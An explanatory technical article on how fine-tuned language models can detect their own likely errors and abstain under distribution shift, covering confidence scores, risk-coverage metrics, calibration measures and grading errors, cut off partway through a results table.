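# Detecting errors and abstaining under distribution shift in fine-tuned language models

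## What does it mean for a language model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong?

In selective prediction, a system answers an input or abstains according to a score that estimates how likely its answer is to be right. This matters for language models because developers usually train and test them on one collection of text and then deploy them on text from elsewhere, where they make more mistakes. By default a language model answers every input, whereas a system that can abstain returns nothing in doubtful cases or passes them to a person or a stronger model.

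Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* that modern large models still tend to overestimate their competence and attempt queries they cannot solve. But much of the controlled evidence on abstention comes from smaller models fine-tuned for a single task, where a researcher can fix the training data and vary how much the test data differs from it.

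### How a fine-tuned model produces a probability

BERT, a Google language model released in versions with 110 and 340 million parameters, is the usual example. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it in two stages. For pretraining, they took 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random and hid most of these. They then adjusted the model's parameters to predict the original tokens from the text on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source.

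Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters, adds a small output layer, and continues training the whole network on labelled examples of one task. This takes little compute. An hour or less on a single Google Cloud TPU, a specialised chip, was enough for every result that Devlin and colleagues reported. RoBERTa, a later model with the same basic architecture and longer pretraining, is fine-tuned in the same way.

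In natural language inference (NLI), the input is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. BERT turns every token of the pair into a vector. The vector of a special token at the front stands for the pair as a whole, and the output layer multiplies it by a matrix of weights to get one score per label. A function called the softmax then converts the scores into numbers that look like probabilities, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum:

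p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all labels j.

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the label with 0.67.

Extractive question answering, where the answer is a span of words in a given passage, uses the same function over a different set of options. Fine-tuning adds two learned vectors, S for the start of the answer and E for its end. For each token i in the passage, with vector T(i), the model computes the dot product S·T(i), and a softmax over all the passage's tokens gives the probability that the answer starts at i. The model computes the probability that the answer ends at i in the same way, using E instead of S. It then uses both vectors to score every candidate span and returns the one with the highest score.

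Softmax outputs sum to one for any input. If a question about chemistry is paired with a passage about football, the model still ranks some span highest and may give it a high probability. Softmax does not ensure that this probability matches the chance that the answer is right. Any match has to come from training, on examples that may look little like the current input.

### Predictor, confidence score, threshold

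A selective system wraps a second decision around the first. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, write it as a pair (f, g). The predictor f is the base model, that is, the fine-tuned model whose predictions are under judgement. The selector g has two parts, a confidence score c(x) for each input x and a threshold γ:

- if c(x) reaches γ, then g(x) = 1 and the system outputs f(x);
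- otherwise g(x) = 0 and the system abstains.

The simplest choice for c(x) is the highest softmax probability, a baseline known as MaxProb. In the NLI example above, MaxProb gives the prediction a confidence of 0.67, so the system answers if the threshold is 0.6 and abstains if it is 0.8. Lowering the threshold raises coverage, the share of inputs the system answers, and usually raises selective risk, the error rate among those answers.

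The selector decides whether the user sees f's prediction but never changes it, so with the base model fixed, an abstention method's performance depends entirely on the quality of c(x). Error detection produces that score. *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (Ye and Durrett, 2021) defines its target as a variable t that equals 1 when f(x) matches the true answer and 0 when it does not. An error detector estimates t for each prediction. Whether the system then abstains, adds a warning label or sends the prediction to human review is a separate choice.

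### From a cheque reader to deep networks

The idea of abstaining predates BERT by about sixty years. In 1957, C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published a paper on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, so Chow let the machine reject them. His 1970 paper analyzed the tradeoff between errors and rejections. Ashok Agrawala reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

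Chow's rule is to reject a pattern when the largest posterior probability, meaning the probability of the likeliest class given the observed data, falls below 1 − t. (This t is a rejection threshold and has nothing to do with Ye and Durrett's variable.) The costs fix its value:

t = (cost of rejecting − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer).

If the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection, then t is 0.2 and the machine should answer only when the top probability is at least 0.8. Chow proved that no other rule rejects less at the same error rate. Even so, rejecting patterns near the 0.8 boundary gives up about four correct answers for each error avoided, because those patterns have about a 20% chance of being misclassified. At a boundary of 0.98 the ratio is 49 to one, so removing the last few errors means rejecting many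 correct answers.

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) still gives this as the optimal rule. Chow's rule has the same form as MaxProb, but it uses the true probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) point out in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that these early solutions cover the case where the underlying distributions are fully known. A softmax output is an estimate from a finite training set, so the proof of optimality does not carry over to it.

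El-Yaniv and Wiener introduced the term "selective classification" and studied what a system can achieve without knowing the data distribution. They assumed noise-free labels and a fixed class of candidate classifiers that contains a perfect one. Their strategy keeps every candidate that fits the training data and answers only when all of these agree. It never errs, because the perfect classifier is among them. With a finite class of candidates, the share of inputs it rejects shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. With linear classifiers, of which there are infinitely many, any error-free system must reject everything under some distributions. El-Yaniv and Wiener also remark that thresholding a classifier's soft scores, "the commonly used heuristic", does not produce the best selector in their setting. So no general theorem justifies thresholding a network's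 top probability, and support for the practice has to be empirical.

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) took trained image classifiers, used the top softmax output as the confidence score, and searched for a threshold that met an error rate chosen by the user. They preferred a target error rate to Chow's costs because meaningful costs are often hard to specify, as with an autopilot that disengages. They also argued that the score need not be a true probability, since it only has to rank inputs correctly. Ideally, it would rank every correct prediction above every wrong one, though they say one cannot expect this.

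Their method assumes that the labelled examples used to set the threshold come from the same distribution as later inputs. Language researchers were late to study selective prediction. As late as 2021, Xin, Tang and colleagues wrote in *The Art of Abstention* that it "has rarely been examined" in their field. When language researchers did take it up, this assumption was one of the first they dropped.

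### Ways for text to be unfamiliar

Text can depart from the training data in several ways, and these do not all threaten a confidence score equally.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. It occurs, for example, when a question-answering model fine-tuned on encyclopaedia passages is applied to newspaper articles. The text differs, but a careful reader would find the answer in the same way.

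Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. If a developer fine-tunes an NLI model on equal numbers of entailment, contradiction and neutral pairs, then deploys it where 90% of pairs are neutral, the model will predict entailment and contradiction too often.

Changing the task changes what counts as correct. "The firm cut 200 jobs in May" entails "The firm cut jobs", so an NLI model should output entailment. If the task is instead to decide whether the two sentences are paraphrases, the strict answer is no, because the second omits the number of jobs and the month.

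In adversarial shift, someone designs the inputs to cause errors. For example, a passage might say that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911, and the question might ask what year she won it. An attacker then adds the sentence "Anna Brown won the Turner Medal in Physics in 1987" to the passage. The correct answer is still 1911, but a model that relies on word overlap between the question and the passage may answer 1987.

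Most real datasets mix these kinds of shift. HotpotQA takes its passages from Wikipedia, as the standard training set does, but many of its questions require several steps of reasoning. TriviaQA differs from the training set in both passages and questions. A drop in accuracy from one dataset to another therefore rarely shows which kind of shift caused it.

Question-answering work nearly always starts from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) fine-tuned a BERT model on SQuAD alone and measured how often its answer exactly matched a reference answer on SQuAD and five other datasets.

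| Dataset | What it contains | Exact matches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | About 100,000 questions that crowd workers wrote on Wikipedia passages | 80.95 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions paired with text from the web | 48.43 |
| HotpotQA | Questions on Wikipedia passages, many needing several steps of reasoning | 44.88 |
| Natural Questions | Questions that people typed into a search engine, with Wikipedia passages | 42.78 |
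| NewsQA | Questions about long news articles | 40.45 |
| SearchQA | *Jeopardy!* clues with snippets from a search engine | 17.98 |

Adversarial SQuAD consists of SQuAD questions whose passages end in a distractor sentence like the one about Anna Brown.

Four more datasets recur in the NLI experiments. SNLI contains sentence pairs based on image captions. MNLI has about 390,000 training pairs and covers many genres of speech and writing. QNLI pairs a question with a sentence from a SQuAD passage, and the task is to decide whether the sentence contains the answer. MRPC is a small set of sentence pairs for paraphrase detection. When Ye and Durrett apply an MNLI model to QNLI or MRPC, both the text and the task change, because QNLI and MRPC have two labels and MNLI has three.

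### Three tasks that resemble error detection

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is correct. A model that is right on 70% of its inputs and outputs a top probability of 0.7 on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which answers to withhold. A model that outputs 0.99 on all its correct answers and 0.95 on all its wrong ones is badly calibrated, yet abstaining below 0.97 removes every error. Selective prediction depends on the order of the scores rather than on their absolute values, which determine calibration. The two still interact, because a model that is overconfident on only some inputs will also rank those inputs too high relative to the rest.

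The terminology in this literature can be confusing. Kamath et al. and Ye and Durrett both use "calibrator" for a second model that predicts whether the base model is right. Ye and Durrett also call the whole task "calibration", though they note in a footnote that the word has historically meant estimating accurate probabilities.

Outlier detection looks for inputs from outside the training distribution. The argument for abstaining on such inputs is that models err on them more often. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call this novelty rejection. They distinguish it from ambiguity rejection, where the input may look ordinary but the model has not learned how inputs relate to answers in that region. A filter that examines only the input, before the predictor runs, typically handles only novelty. They observe that such a filter often rejects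 poorly because it cannot take the predictor's mistakes into account.

In the table above, the SQuAD model still answers 40 to 50% of questions correctly on four of the five unfamiliar datasets, so such a filter would discard many correct answers. The exception is SearchQA, where accuracy is only 18% and refusing every question would discard few. On a test set that is half SQuAD and half an equal mix of the five other datasets, the model would get about 40 of every 50 SQuAD questions right and about 19 of every 50 others. With a flawless outlier detector, it would answer only the SQuAD questions. That would discard roughly a third of its correct answers and still let through all ten or so errors on SQuAD.

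Kamath and colleagues also directly tested whether unfamiliarity predicts error, using half-and-half mixtures of SQuAD and out-of-domain (OOD) questions. They trained an outlier detector to predict whether a question came from SQuAD, and compared it with their learned calibrator, which predicts whether the base model is right. Both used the same type of model, training data and input features. The training data included some OOD questions, but from a different dataset than those in the test mixture. The measure was AURC, the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, where lower is better. The outlier detector scored 24.23 and the learned calibrator 18.47, while plain MaxProb, which needs no extra training, scored 20.54. Since the two trained models differed only in what they had to predict, the comparison is fairly well controlled, and it suggests that unfamiliarity is a poor stand-in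 for error.

Recognising unanswerable questions is a task related to selective prediction. SQuAD 2.0 extends the original dataset with questions that no person or system could answer from the given passage. Selective prediction, however, concerns questions that a particular model would get wrong, including many that a person would find easy.

Kamath and colleagues found almost no sign that training on unanswerable questions helps a model abstain when it is likely to be wrong. With a base model trained on SQuAD 2.0, the learned calibrator reached an AURC of 18.38, against 18.47 with the original SQuAD model, and MaxProb got slightly worse, at 20.81 against 20.54. Transfer in the other direction was weak too. When they used low confidence as a signal that a SQuAD 2.0 question was unanswerable, the calibrator scored 54.0% and MaxProb 53.1%, compared with 48.9% for always giving the majority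 response. The likely reason is that the unanswerable questions closely resemble those in the original SQuAD, yet a model trained on that dataset gets all of them wrong. The same model gets nearly half of TriviaQA's questions right, although they come with quite different text.

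## How is the trade between coverage and accuracy measured?

Each AURC score quoted so far, such as 20.54 for MaxProb, reduces a curve to one number. To see how, suppose a base model makes ten predictions, six of them right, and a confidence score ranks them from most to least confident. With 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, the order is 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. As the confidence threshold falls, the system gives these answers one at a time, from left to right.

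### The risk-coverage curve

With N test inputs and a threshold γ, the two quantities are:

coverage = (number of inputs with c(x) ≥ γ) / N

selective risk = (number of wrong answers with c(x) ≥ γ) / (number of inputs with c(x) ≥ γ)

The last column of the table shows the lowest risk any confidence score could reach with this base model. A score reaches this risk by ranking all six right answers first.

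| Answers given | Latest answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Lowest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | 40% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 5 | right | 50% | 0.200 | 0 |
| 6 | right | 60% | 0.167 | 0 |
| 7 | wrong | 70% | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| 8 | right | 80% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 9 | wrong | 90% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 0.400 | 0.400 |

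The risk is zero up to 30% coverage, rises to 0.25 at the first error, and falls to 0.167 after two correct answers. It rises again at the seventh answer, falls at the eighth, and ends at 0.4, the base model's ordinary error rate. The curve for every confidence score on this model ends at that point, because the order in which answers are ranked doesn't affect the risk once the system answers everything.

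Kamath and colleagues summarize the curve with a single point, the largest coverage at which accuracy is at least 80%. In this example that coverage is 60%, where five of six answers are right. Accuracy falls to 75% after four answers and then recovers, so finding this point requires checking the whole curve.

AURC uses every point. If R(i) is the selective risk among the i most confident predictions, then

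AURC = (1/N) Σ R(i), with i running from 1 to N.

The ten risks in the table add up to 1.886, so AURC, their average, is 0.189. The ideal order would give 0.113. Kamath and colleagues multiply AURC by 100, so their 20.54 is 0.2054 on this scale.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, use an equivalent form in which each error appears only once. An error in place k, counting from the most confident prediction, adds

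(1/N) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/N).

AURC depends heavily on a few very confident mistakes. The wrong answer in fourth place adds 0.110 to AURC, more than half of the total, while the one in tenth place adds 0.010. An error in first place would add 0.293.

In extractive question answering, an answer can be partly right. The usual measure of partial credit is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of predicted words that appear in the reference answer and the share of reference words that appear in the prediction. If the reference is "1911" and the model returns "in May 1911", the shares are 1/3 and 1, and F1 is 0.5. Ye and Durrett plot the average F1 of the answered questions against coverage and report the area under that curve, where a larger area is better.

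This curve shows how much abstaining helps. Their RoBERTa model, fine-tuned on SQuAD, has an average F1 of 62.1 on all TriviaQA questions. If it answers only the quarter with the highest MaxProb, the average rises to 82.1. On Adversarial SQuAD, the same step raises the average only from 68.0 to 72.4, because MaxProb barely separates good answers from bad ones there.

### How a better base model can hide a worse ranking

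AURC depends both on how often the base model is right and on how well the score ranks its answers. If the ranking is random, the answers kept at any coverage have on average the same error rate as the whole set, so the expected AURC equals the base model's error rate. A model with 85% accuracy would then get about 0.15, which is better than the 0.189 in the example even though its confidence scores are random.

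AUROC isolates the ranking. It looks at every pair made of one right and one wrong prediction:

If every right prediction is paired with every wrong one, AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the right prediction scores higher, with each tie counted as half.

The example has 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The wrong prediction in fourth place outranks three right ones, and the wrong prediction in seventh place outranks one. The other 20 pairs are in the correct order, so AUROC is 20/24, or 0.833. Random scores give 0.5 on average, whatever the model's accuracy.

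*On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing* (Gu and Hopkins, 2023) shows that area measures can be badly misleading when used to compare models. It uses the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the accuracy of the answers given and recall is the share of all correct predictions that the system lets through. In its example, a model that is right on six of ten inputs scores 0.863, and one that is right on nine of ten scores 0.865. Random confidence would average about 0.64 for the first model and 0.91 for the second, so the first model's confidence ranks its answers much better than chance, while the second's ranks them worse than chance. Gu and Hopkins note that risk-coverage curves share this drawback.

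Xin and colleagues earlier proposed counting misordered pairs and dividing by N². Both rankings contain seven misordered pairs, so both score 0.07 and the problem remains. Gu and Hopkins instead divide by the number of pairs with one right and one wrong prediction, then subtract the result from one. Their measure, called refinement, gives 0.708 for the first ranking and 0.222 for the second. When there are no ties, it equals AUROC.

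The same confusion arises with real models. *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2023) reports both kinds of measure for a fine-tuned version of the 350-million-parameter model OPT-350M. The confidence score is perplexity, which reflects the probability the model assigned to its own answer. The AUROC is 75.6 on TriviaQA and 72.4 on SQuAD, so the ranking is slightly better on TriviaQA. Yet the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which plots accuracy instead of risk against coverage, is 17.7 on TriviaQA and 76.1 on SQuAD. Most of that difference must come from how many questions the model gets right.

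AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how many answers are wrong. A method that retrains the base model could raise AUROC even if the model makes more mistakes. Gu and Hopkins therefore report refinement alongside the area under the precision-recall curve for methods that change the training loss. They also train ten models per method on each of six language tasks and find considerable variation between runs that differ only in random seed, so a small difference between methods in a single run is weak evidence that one is better.

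When the base model stays fixed, any difference in AURC comes entirely from how the methods rank its predictions. Kamath et al., for example, compare the learned calibrator with MaxProb on the same BERT predictions.

### Taking accuracy out of the score

A simple repair is to subtract AURC*, the lowest AURC that the base model allows:

excess AURC = AURC − AURC*.

In the example, the excess AURC is 0.189 − 0.113 = 0.076. For the BERT model on mixtures of SQuAD and OOD questions, Kamath et al. give a best possible AURC of 9.64 and a MaxProb AURC of 20.54, so MaxProb's excess is 10.90.

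The subtraction removes only part of the effect of accuracy. With ten predictions and random confidence, the expected excess is 0.287 for a model with six right answers and 0.090 for a model with nine. The more accurate model looks about three times better even though both rankings are equally useless.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, trace this to selective risk itself. Its denominator is the number of answers given, so an early error counts against very few answers. They propose a generalized risk that divides by all inputs:

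generalized risk = (number of wrong answers with c(x) ≥ γ) / N.

In the example, this rises by 0.1 at each error and never falls. The area under it, AUGRC, is the share of inputs that receive a wrong answer, averaged over coverage levels. It follows directly from AUROC and the base model's accuracy, a:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)².

With an AUROC of 20/24 and an accuracy of 0.6, the two terms are 0.04 and 0.08, for a total of 0.12. The first term is the amount that imperfect ranking adds, and the second is the amount due to the base model's errors even under a perfect ranking.

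AURC and AUGRC can disagree even when accuracy is the same. Take two other orders of six right and four wrong predictions:

- 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 has one very confident error and an AUROC of 0.75;
- 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 has an AUROC of 0.67.

AURC is 0.358 for the first order and 0.231 for the second. Lower values are better, so the second order scores better on AURC even though it has more misranked pairs. AUGRC is 0.14 for the first and 0.16 for the second, so the first order scores better, as it does on AUROC.

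The choice of metric matters in practice, at least for images. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one method had higher accuracy and a better confidence ranking than another but a worse AURC, because it made a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

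Whether the heavy weight on confident errors is a flaw depends on the purpose. A developer who plans to answer only the safest tenth of inputs should care most about errors there, though selective risk at 10% coverage would measure them more directly. For comparing methods in general, the case for AUGRC is stronger. The question-answering studies by Kamath et al. and by Ye and Durrett predate AUGRC, so the areas they report are safest to compare within one base model and one test set.

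Neither measure explains why a system falls short. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines a gap at each coverage level as the best possible accuracy minus the actual accuracy. For a base model with accuracy a, the best possible accuracy at coverage c is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c when c is higher. In the example, the gap is 0.25 at 40% coverage and 0.167 at 60%. It is zero from 80% onward because the system has given all six right answers by then. Averaged over the ten coverage levels, the gap is 0.076, the same as excess AURC.

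They then prove an upper bound on the gap, as the sum of five terms:

- Bayes noise: some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible predictor would err on them.
- Approximation error: the base model falls short of that best predictor.
- Ranking error: the score accepts the wrong inputs. This term is the average chance of being right among the inputs that an ideal ranking would accept, minus the same average among those the system actually accepts.
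- Statistical noise: the test set is finite. This term shrinks with the square root of its size.
- Remaining slack: training is imperfect, and the test data may come from another distribution.

A better confidence score mainly reduces the ranking error, so it may never bring a system close to the ideal curve. Kamath and colleagues likewise caution that their "best possible" figures may not be achievable. The decomposition is hard to use as an exact account because it is a bound, its terms can affect one another, and several of them require the true probability that a prediction is right, which is unknown for real text. Rabanser and Papernot tested it mostly on synthetic data and images. In their image tests, stronger corruption pushed the actual curve further below the ideal.

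### What calibration error adds

So far the example has needed only an order. Calibration also needs values, so suppose the ten confidences fall from 0.99 to 0.81 in steps of 0.02. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in bin m) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|.

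With bins of width 0.1, the top five predictions fall in one bin, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.8. The bottom five fall in another, with an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.4. ECE is therefore 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.30.

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, assigning a confidence of 0.6 to every answer gives an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so the confidence is useless for choosing which questions to answer. Assigning 0.4 to every right answer and 0.3 to every wrong one gives an AUROC of 1 but an ECE of 0.48.

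Si, Min and colleagues (2022) found in *Re-Examining Calibration* that a confidence score can have the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) even if it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They trained a question-answering system on Natural Questions and tested it on HotpotQA, where it got 24.5% of answers right. One baseline gave every answer the same confidence, equal to the system's accuracy on held-out Natural Questions data. Its ECE was the lowest of all the methods compared, at 11.3 against 44.4 for the unadjusted system.

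ECE can also hide errors inside a bin, where overconfidence on some predictions cancels underconfidence on others. Si and colleagues propose the macro-average calibration error (MacroCE), which drops the bins and gives right and wrong predictions equal weight:

MacroCE = ½ × (average of 1 − confidence over right predictions + average confidence over wrong predictions).

In the example the two averages are 0.073 and 0.860, so MacroCE is 0.467. Giving every prediction the same confidence always yields 0.5. MacroCE simplifies to (1 − d)/2, where d is the average confidence on right answers minus the average on wrong ones, so it measures separation more than calibration. Lowering all ten confidences by 0.3 halves ECE to 0.15 but leaves MacroCE unchanged. MacroCE also depends on the spacing of the confidences as well as their ranking. Spreading the same ten predictions evenly from 0.95 to 0.05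 lowers it to 0.333, while AUROC stays at 0.833.

Si and colleagues tested MacroCE against human decisions. Twenty annotators, five in each condition, judged whether the system's answers to 100 questions were right. In one condition, they saw confidences adjusted for low ECE. In another, they saw a confidence of 1 if enough versions of the model saved during training agreed on the answer, and 0 otherwise. The second method had a much worse ECE (33.1 against 4.7) but a better MacroCE (31.7 against 42.5), and annotators who saw its scores judged more accurately, with an F1 of 0.58 against 0.54. This supports MacroCE, though the groups were small. *CATfOOD* (2023), a study of question answering outside the training domain, adopts MacroCE for the same reasons. Si and colleagues concede that MacroCE suits some uses badly, since a middling confidence is sometimes appropriate.

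Recalibration usually does little for selective prediction. Any adjustment that preserves the order of the scores leaves AURC, AUROC and the ideal gap unchanged. Temperature scaling, the most common adjustment, divides the scores z(k) by a constant T before the softmax. It preserves the order of MaxProb across inputs when there are two labels, but may not when there are three. For example, scores of 3, 2.9 and −10 give a top probability of 0.52, while scores of 1, 0 and 0 give 0.58. At T = 3 these become 0.50 and 0.41, which reverses their order. In Rabanser and Papernot's image experiments, temperature scaling consistently improved ECE but left the gap largely unchanged.

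The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 or 0), combines calibration and ranking. It is 0.301 for the ten confidences above and 0.24 for a constant 0.6, so the useless score again looks better. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports that recalibration cut the Brier score of a much larger language model, Qwen3-14B, from 0.314 to 0.189 on 1,784 TriviaQA answers, while AUROC stayed at 0.779.

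A correct average can also hide poor individual decisions. Yang and colleagues trained a model to decide which maths problems to attempt and which to pass to a stronger system. One version chose to attempt 82.4% of them, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its decisions were right, compared with 81.8% if it had attempted every problem.

### Who is in the test set

A test on only out-of-distribution (OOD) questions measures how well a score ranks those questions against one another. A test that mixes in familiar questions also measures how well the score ranks familiar questions against OOD ones, and this can largely determine the result. Given the BERT model's accuracies on SQuAD and the five other datasets, a score that only separated SQuAD questions from the rest would have an AUROC of about 0.72 on a half-and-half mixture, but 0.5 on either half alone.

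Adding familiar questions to the test set also raises accuracy, which raises any area measure. For Ye and Durrett's RoBERTa model, MaxProb's area under the coverage-F1 curve was 76.7 on TriviaQA alone and 88.7 on a mixture of TriviaQA and SQuAD, with the same model and confidence score.

The comparison between methods changed too. A calibrator using the features from Kamath et al. scored 76.6 on TriviaQA alone, no better than MaxProb, but 91.4 on the mixture when trained on SQuAD and HotpotQA examples. Its training data differed between the two tests, so the mix of test questions was not the only cause. When Kamath et al. varied the share of SQuAD questions, the calibrator's advantage nearly disappeared at both extremes.

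Varshney and colleagues report in-domain, OOD and adversarial results separately. Separate results show where a method works, but not whether a confidence of 0.8 means the same on a familiar question as on an unfamiliar one. That also matters when a deployed system uses one threshold for all its users. A test set that mixes familiar and unfamiliar questions should match the proportions those users produce, which developers seldom know in advance.

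### Thresholds chosen before and after the test

Another limitation of coverage at 80% accuracy is that it uses the best threshold in hindsight, whereas a deployed system must use one chosen in advance. In the example, placing the threshold just below the sixth prediction requires the correct answers to all ten test questions. Kamath and colleagues likewise read this measure off the test curve.

Terven and colleagues fixed their thresholds beforehand. They asked Qwen3-14B whether each of its own answers was true, used 500 TriviaQA questions to convert its response into a probability that the answer was right, and let the system answer only when this probability exceeded 0.65. On 2,000 new TriviaQA questions, the system answered 40.2% and got 23.0% of those answers wrong. They then applied the same conversion and threshold to 500 questions from Natural Questions. The system answered 21.2%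 of these and got 63.2% of its answers wrong, although each had an estimated probability above 0.65 of being right.

At a threshold of 0.85, the system gave two correct answers on TriviaQA and one wrong answer on Natural Questions. Its selective risk, the error rate among the questions it answers, was therefore 0% on TriviaQA and 100% on Natural Questions. These figures mean little with so few answers, and a reported risk is hard to interpret without the number of answers it is based on.

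To score decisions at a fixed threshold τ, Terven and colleagues award 1 − τ for a right answer, subtract τ for a wrong one and give zero for abstaining. With C right and E wrong answers, the average is

utility = ((1 − τ) × C − τ × E) / N.

This utility uses Chow's costs again, and it can disagree with coverage at a target accuracy. With τ at 0.8, giving the first six answers in the example yields a utility of (0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1) / 10 = 0.02, while stopping after three yields 0.06. The six answers together meet the 80% target, but only because the first three, which are certain to be right, make up for the next three, of which only two are right. A user who needs every answer to be at least 80% likely to be right should prefer the shorter list.

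### When the grader is wrong

All these measures assume that each prediction has been correctly marked right or wrong. Question-answering studies usually use exact matching, which accepts an answer only if it equals a reference answer after small adjustments, such as to punctuation, so a valid synonym counts as an error.

Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 of the calibrator's most overconfident errors for each of two pairs of datasets. With NewsQA as the known OOD data and TriviaQA as the unknown, 62% of these "errors" were acceptable answers, meaning valid alternatives or spans slightly different from the reference. With HotpotQA as the unknown data, 34% were acceptable. Misgraded answers are likely to be more common among the most confident errors, so these percentages are weak evidence of the rate among all errors.

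Those errors also raise AURC the most. If the fourth-ranked answer in the example had been marked wrong by mistake, correcting that one grade out of ten would lower AURC from 0.189 to 0.079, raise coverage at 80% accuracy from 60% to 80%, and raise AUROC from 0.833 to 0.952.

Some answers that count as right under exact matching are doubtful too. Kamath and colleagues also examined cases where the system abstained even though its answer matched the reference. On TriviaQA, the passage lacked enough evidence for the answer in 25% of these cases. On HotpotQA, the right answer was the only plausible span in the passage in 65% of them, so the model may have guessed it. Low confidence was reasonable in both situations, but the measures count it as a failure.

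Terven and colleagues audited exact matching in October 2026 using 150 responses, half from TriviaQA and half from Natural Questions. ChatGPT proposed a label for each response, and one person reviewed them all. The reviewer confirmed all 64 responses that exact matching had accepted. Of the 62 answers it had rejected, the reviewer judged 40 correct, 19 wrong and three unclear. The sample was chosen to cover different kinds of cases, so these counts do not give an error rate for the full test sets. The reviewer could also see the reference answers and ChatGPT's suggestions, and no second person reviewed the responses independently.

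The corrections affected comparisons less than absolute scores. On TriviaQA, the utility advantage of their learned answer selector over the simpler confidence filter fell from 0.0183 to 0.0180. On Natural Questions, the selector's utility rose from −0.012 to −0.004, close to the zero that a system would score by never answering. Responses outside the audit kept their exact-match labels, so a full regrading could change these figures further.

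## Why does the model's own probability mislead when domains are mixed?

MaxProb needs no extra training and no extra data. For an input x with a set of possible answers Y(x), it takes the probability of the answer that the system would give anyway:

c(x) = max p(y | x), over all y in Y(x).

Y(x) contains three labels in NLI, but in extractive question answering it contains every span in the passage, which is over 11,000 spans for a 150-token passage.

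### Why MaxProb works on familiar text

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, established MaxProb as the standard baseline. They trained small networks on six text datasets and tested each network on held-out text from the same dataset. AUROC ranged from 0.82, for judging whether film reviews were positive, to 0.96, for labelling parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*. The probabilities were misleading when taken at face value, since the film-review classifier had an average top probability of 0.74 on the reviews it got wrong. But its correct predictions tended to have even higher probabilities, so the probabilities were still useful for ranking predictions.

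The training loss helps explain this success. Training minimises the average of −log p(correct label), and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that the expected loss is lowest only when p matches the true probability of each label. On text like the training data, MaxProb therefore approximates the posterior probability in Chow's rule, though it is often too high. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower the loss by pushing the probabilities closer to 1. If this inflates every confidence in a similar way, the ranking of examples by confidence stays the same.

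The training loss does not constrain the model's probabilities on inputs unlike its training data. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 0.91. Their tagger, trained on newspaper text, averaged a top probability of 0.93 on words from weblogs, and MaxProb separated weblog words from newspaper words with an AUROC of only 0.61.

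### One temperature for two kinds of text

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, measured how well the probabilities of BERT and RoBERTa hold up on unfamiliar text. They fine-tuned 110-million-parameter versions of both models on one dataset per task, then tested them on that dataset and on a second one:

- For NLI, they trained on SNLI and also tested on MNLI.
- For paraphrase detection, they trained on Quora Question Pairs (QQP) and also tested on TwitterPPDB, a set of paired tweets.
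- For commonsense reasoning, they trained on SWAG, where the task is to pick the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. They also tested on HellaSWAG, a harder version whose examples exploit statistical biases in pretrained models.

The table gives averages over five fine-tuning runs, with ECE in percentage points. The last column shows the out-of-domain ECE after temperature scaling.

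| Datasets | Model | Accuracy in-domain | Accuracy OOD | ECE in-domain | ECE OOD | ECE OOD, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
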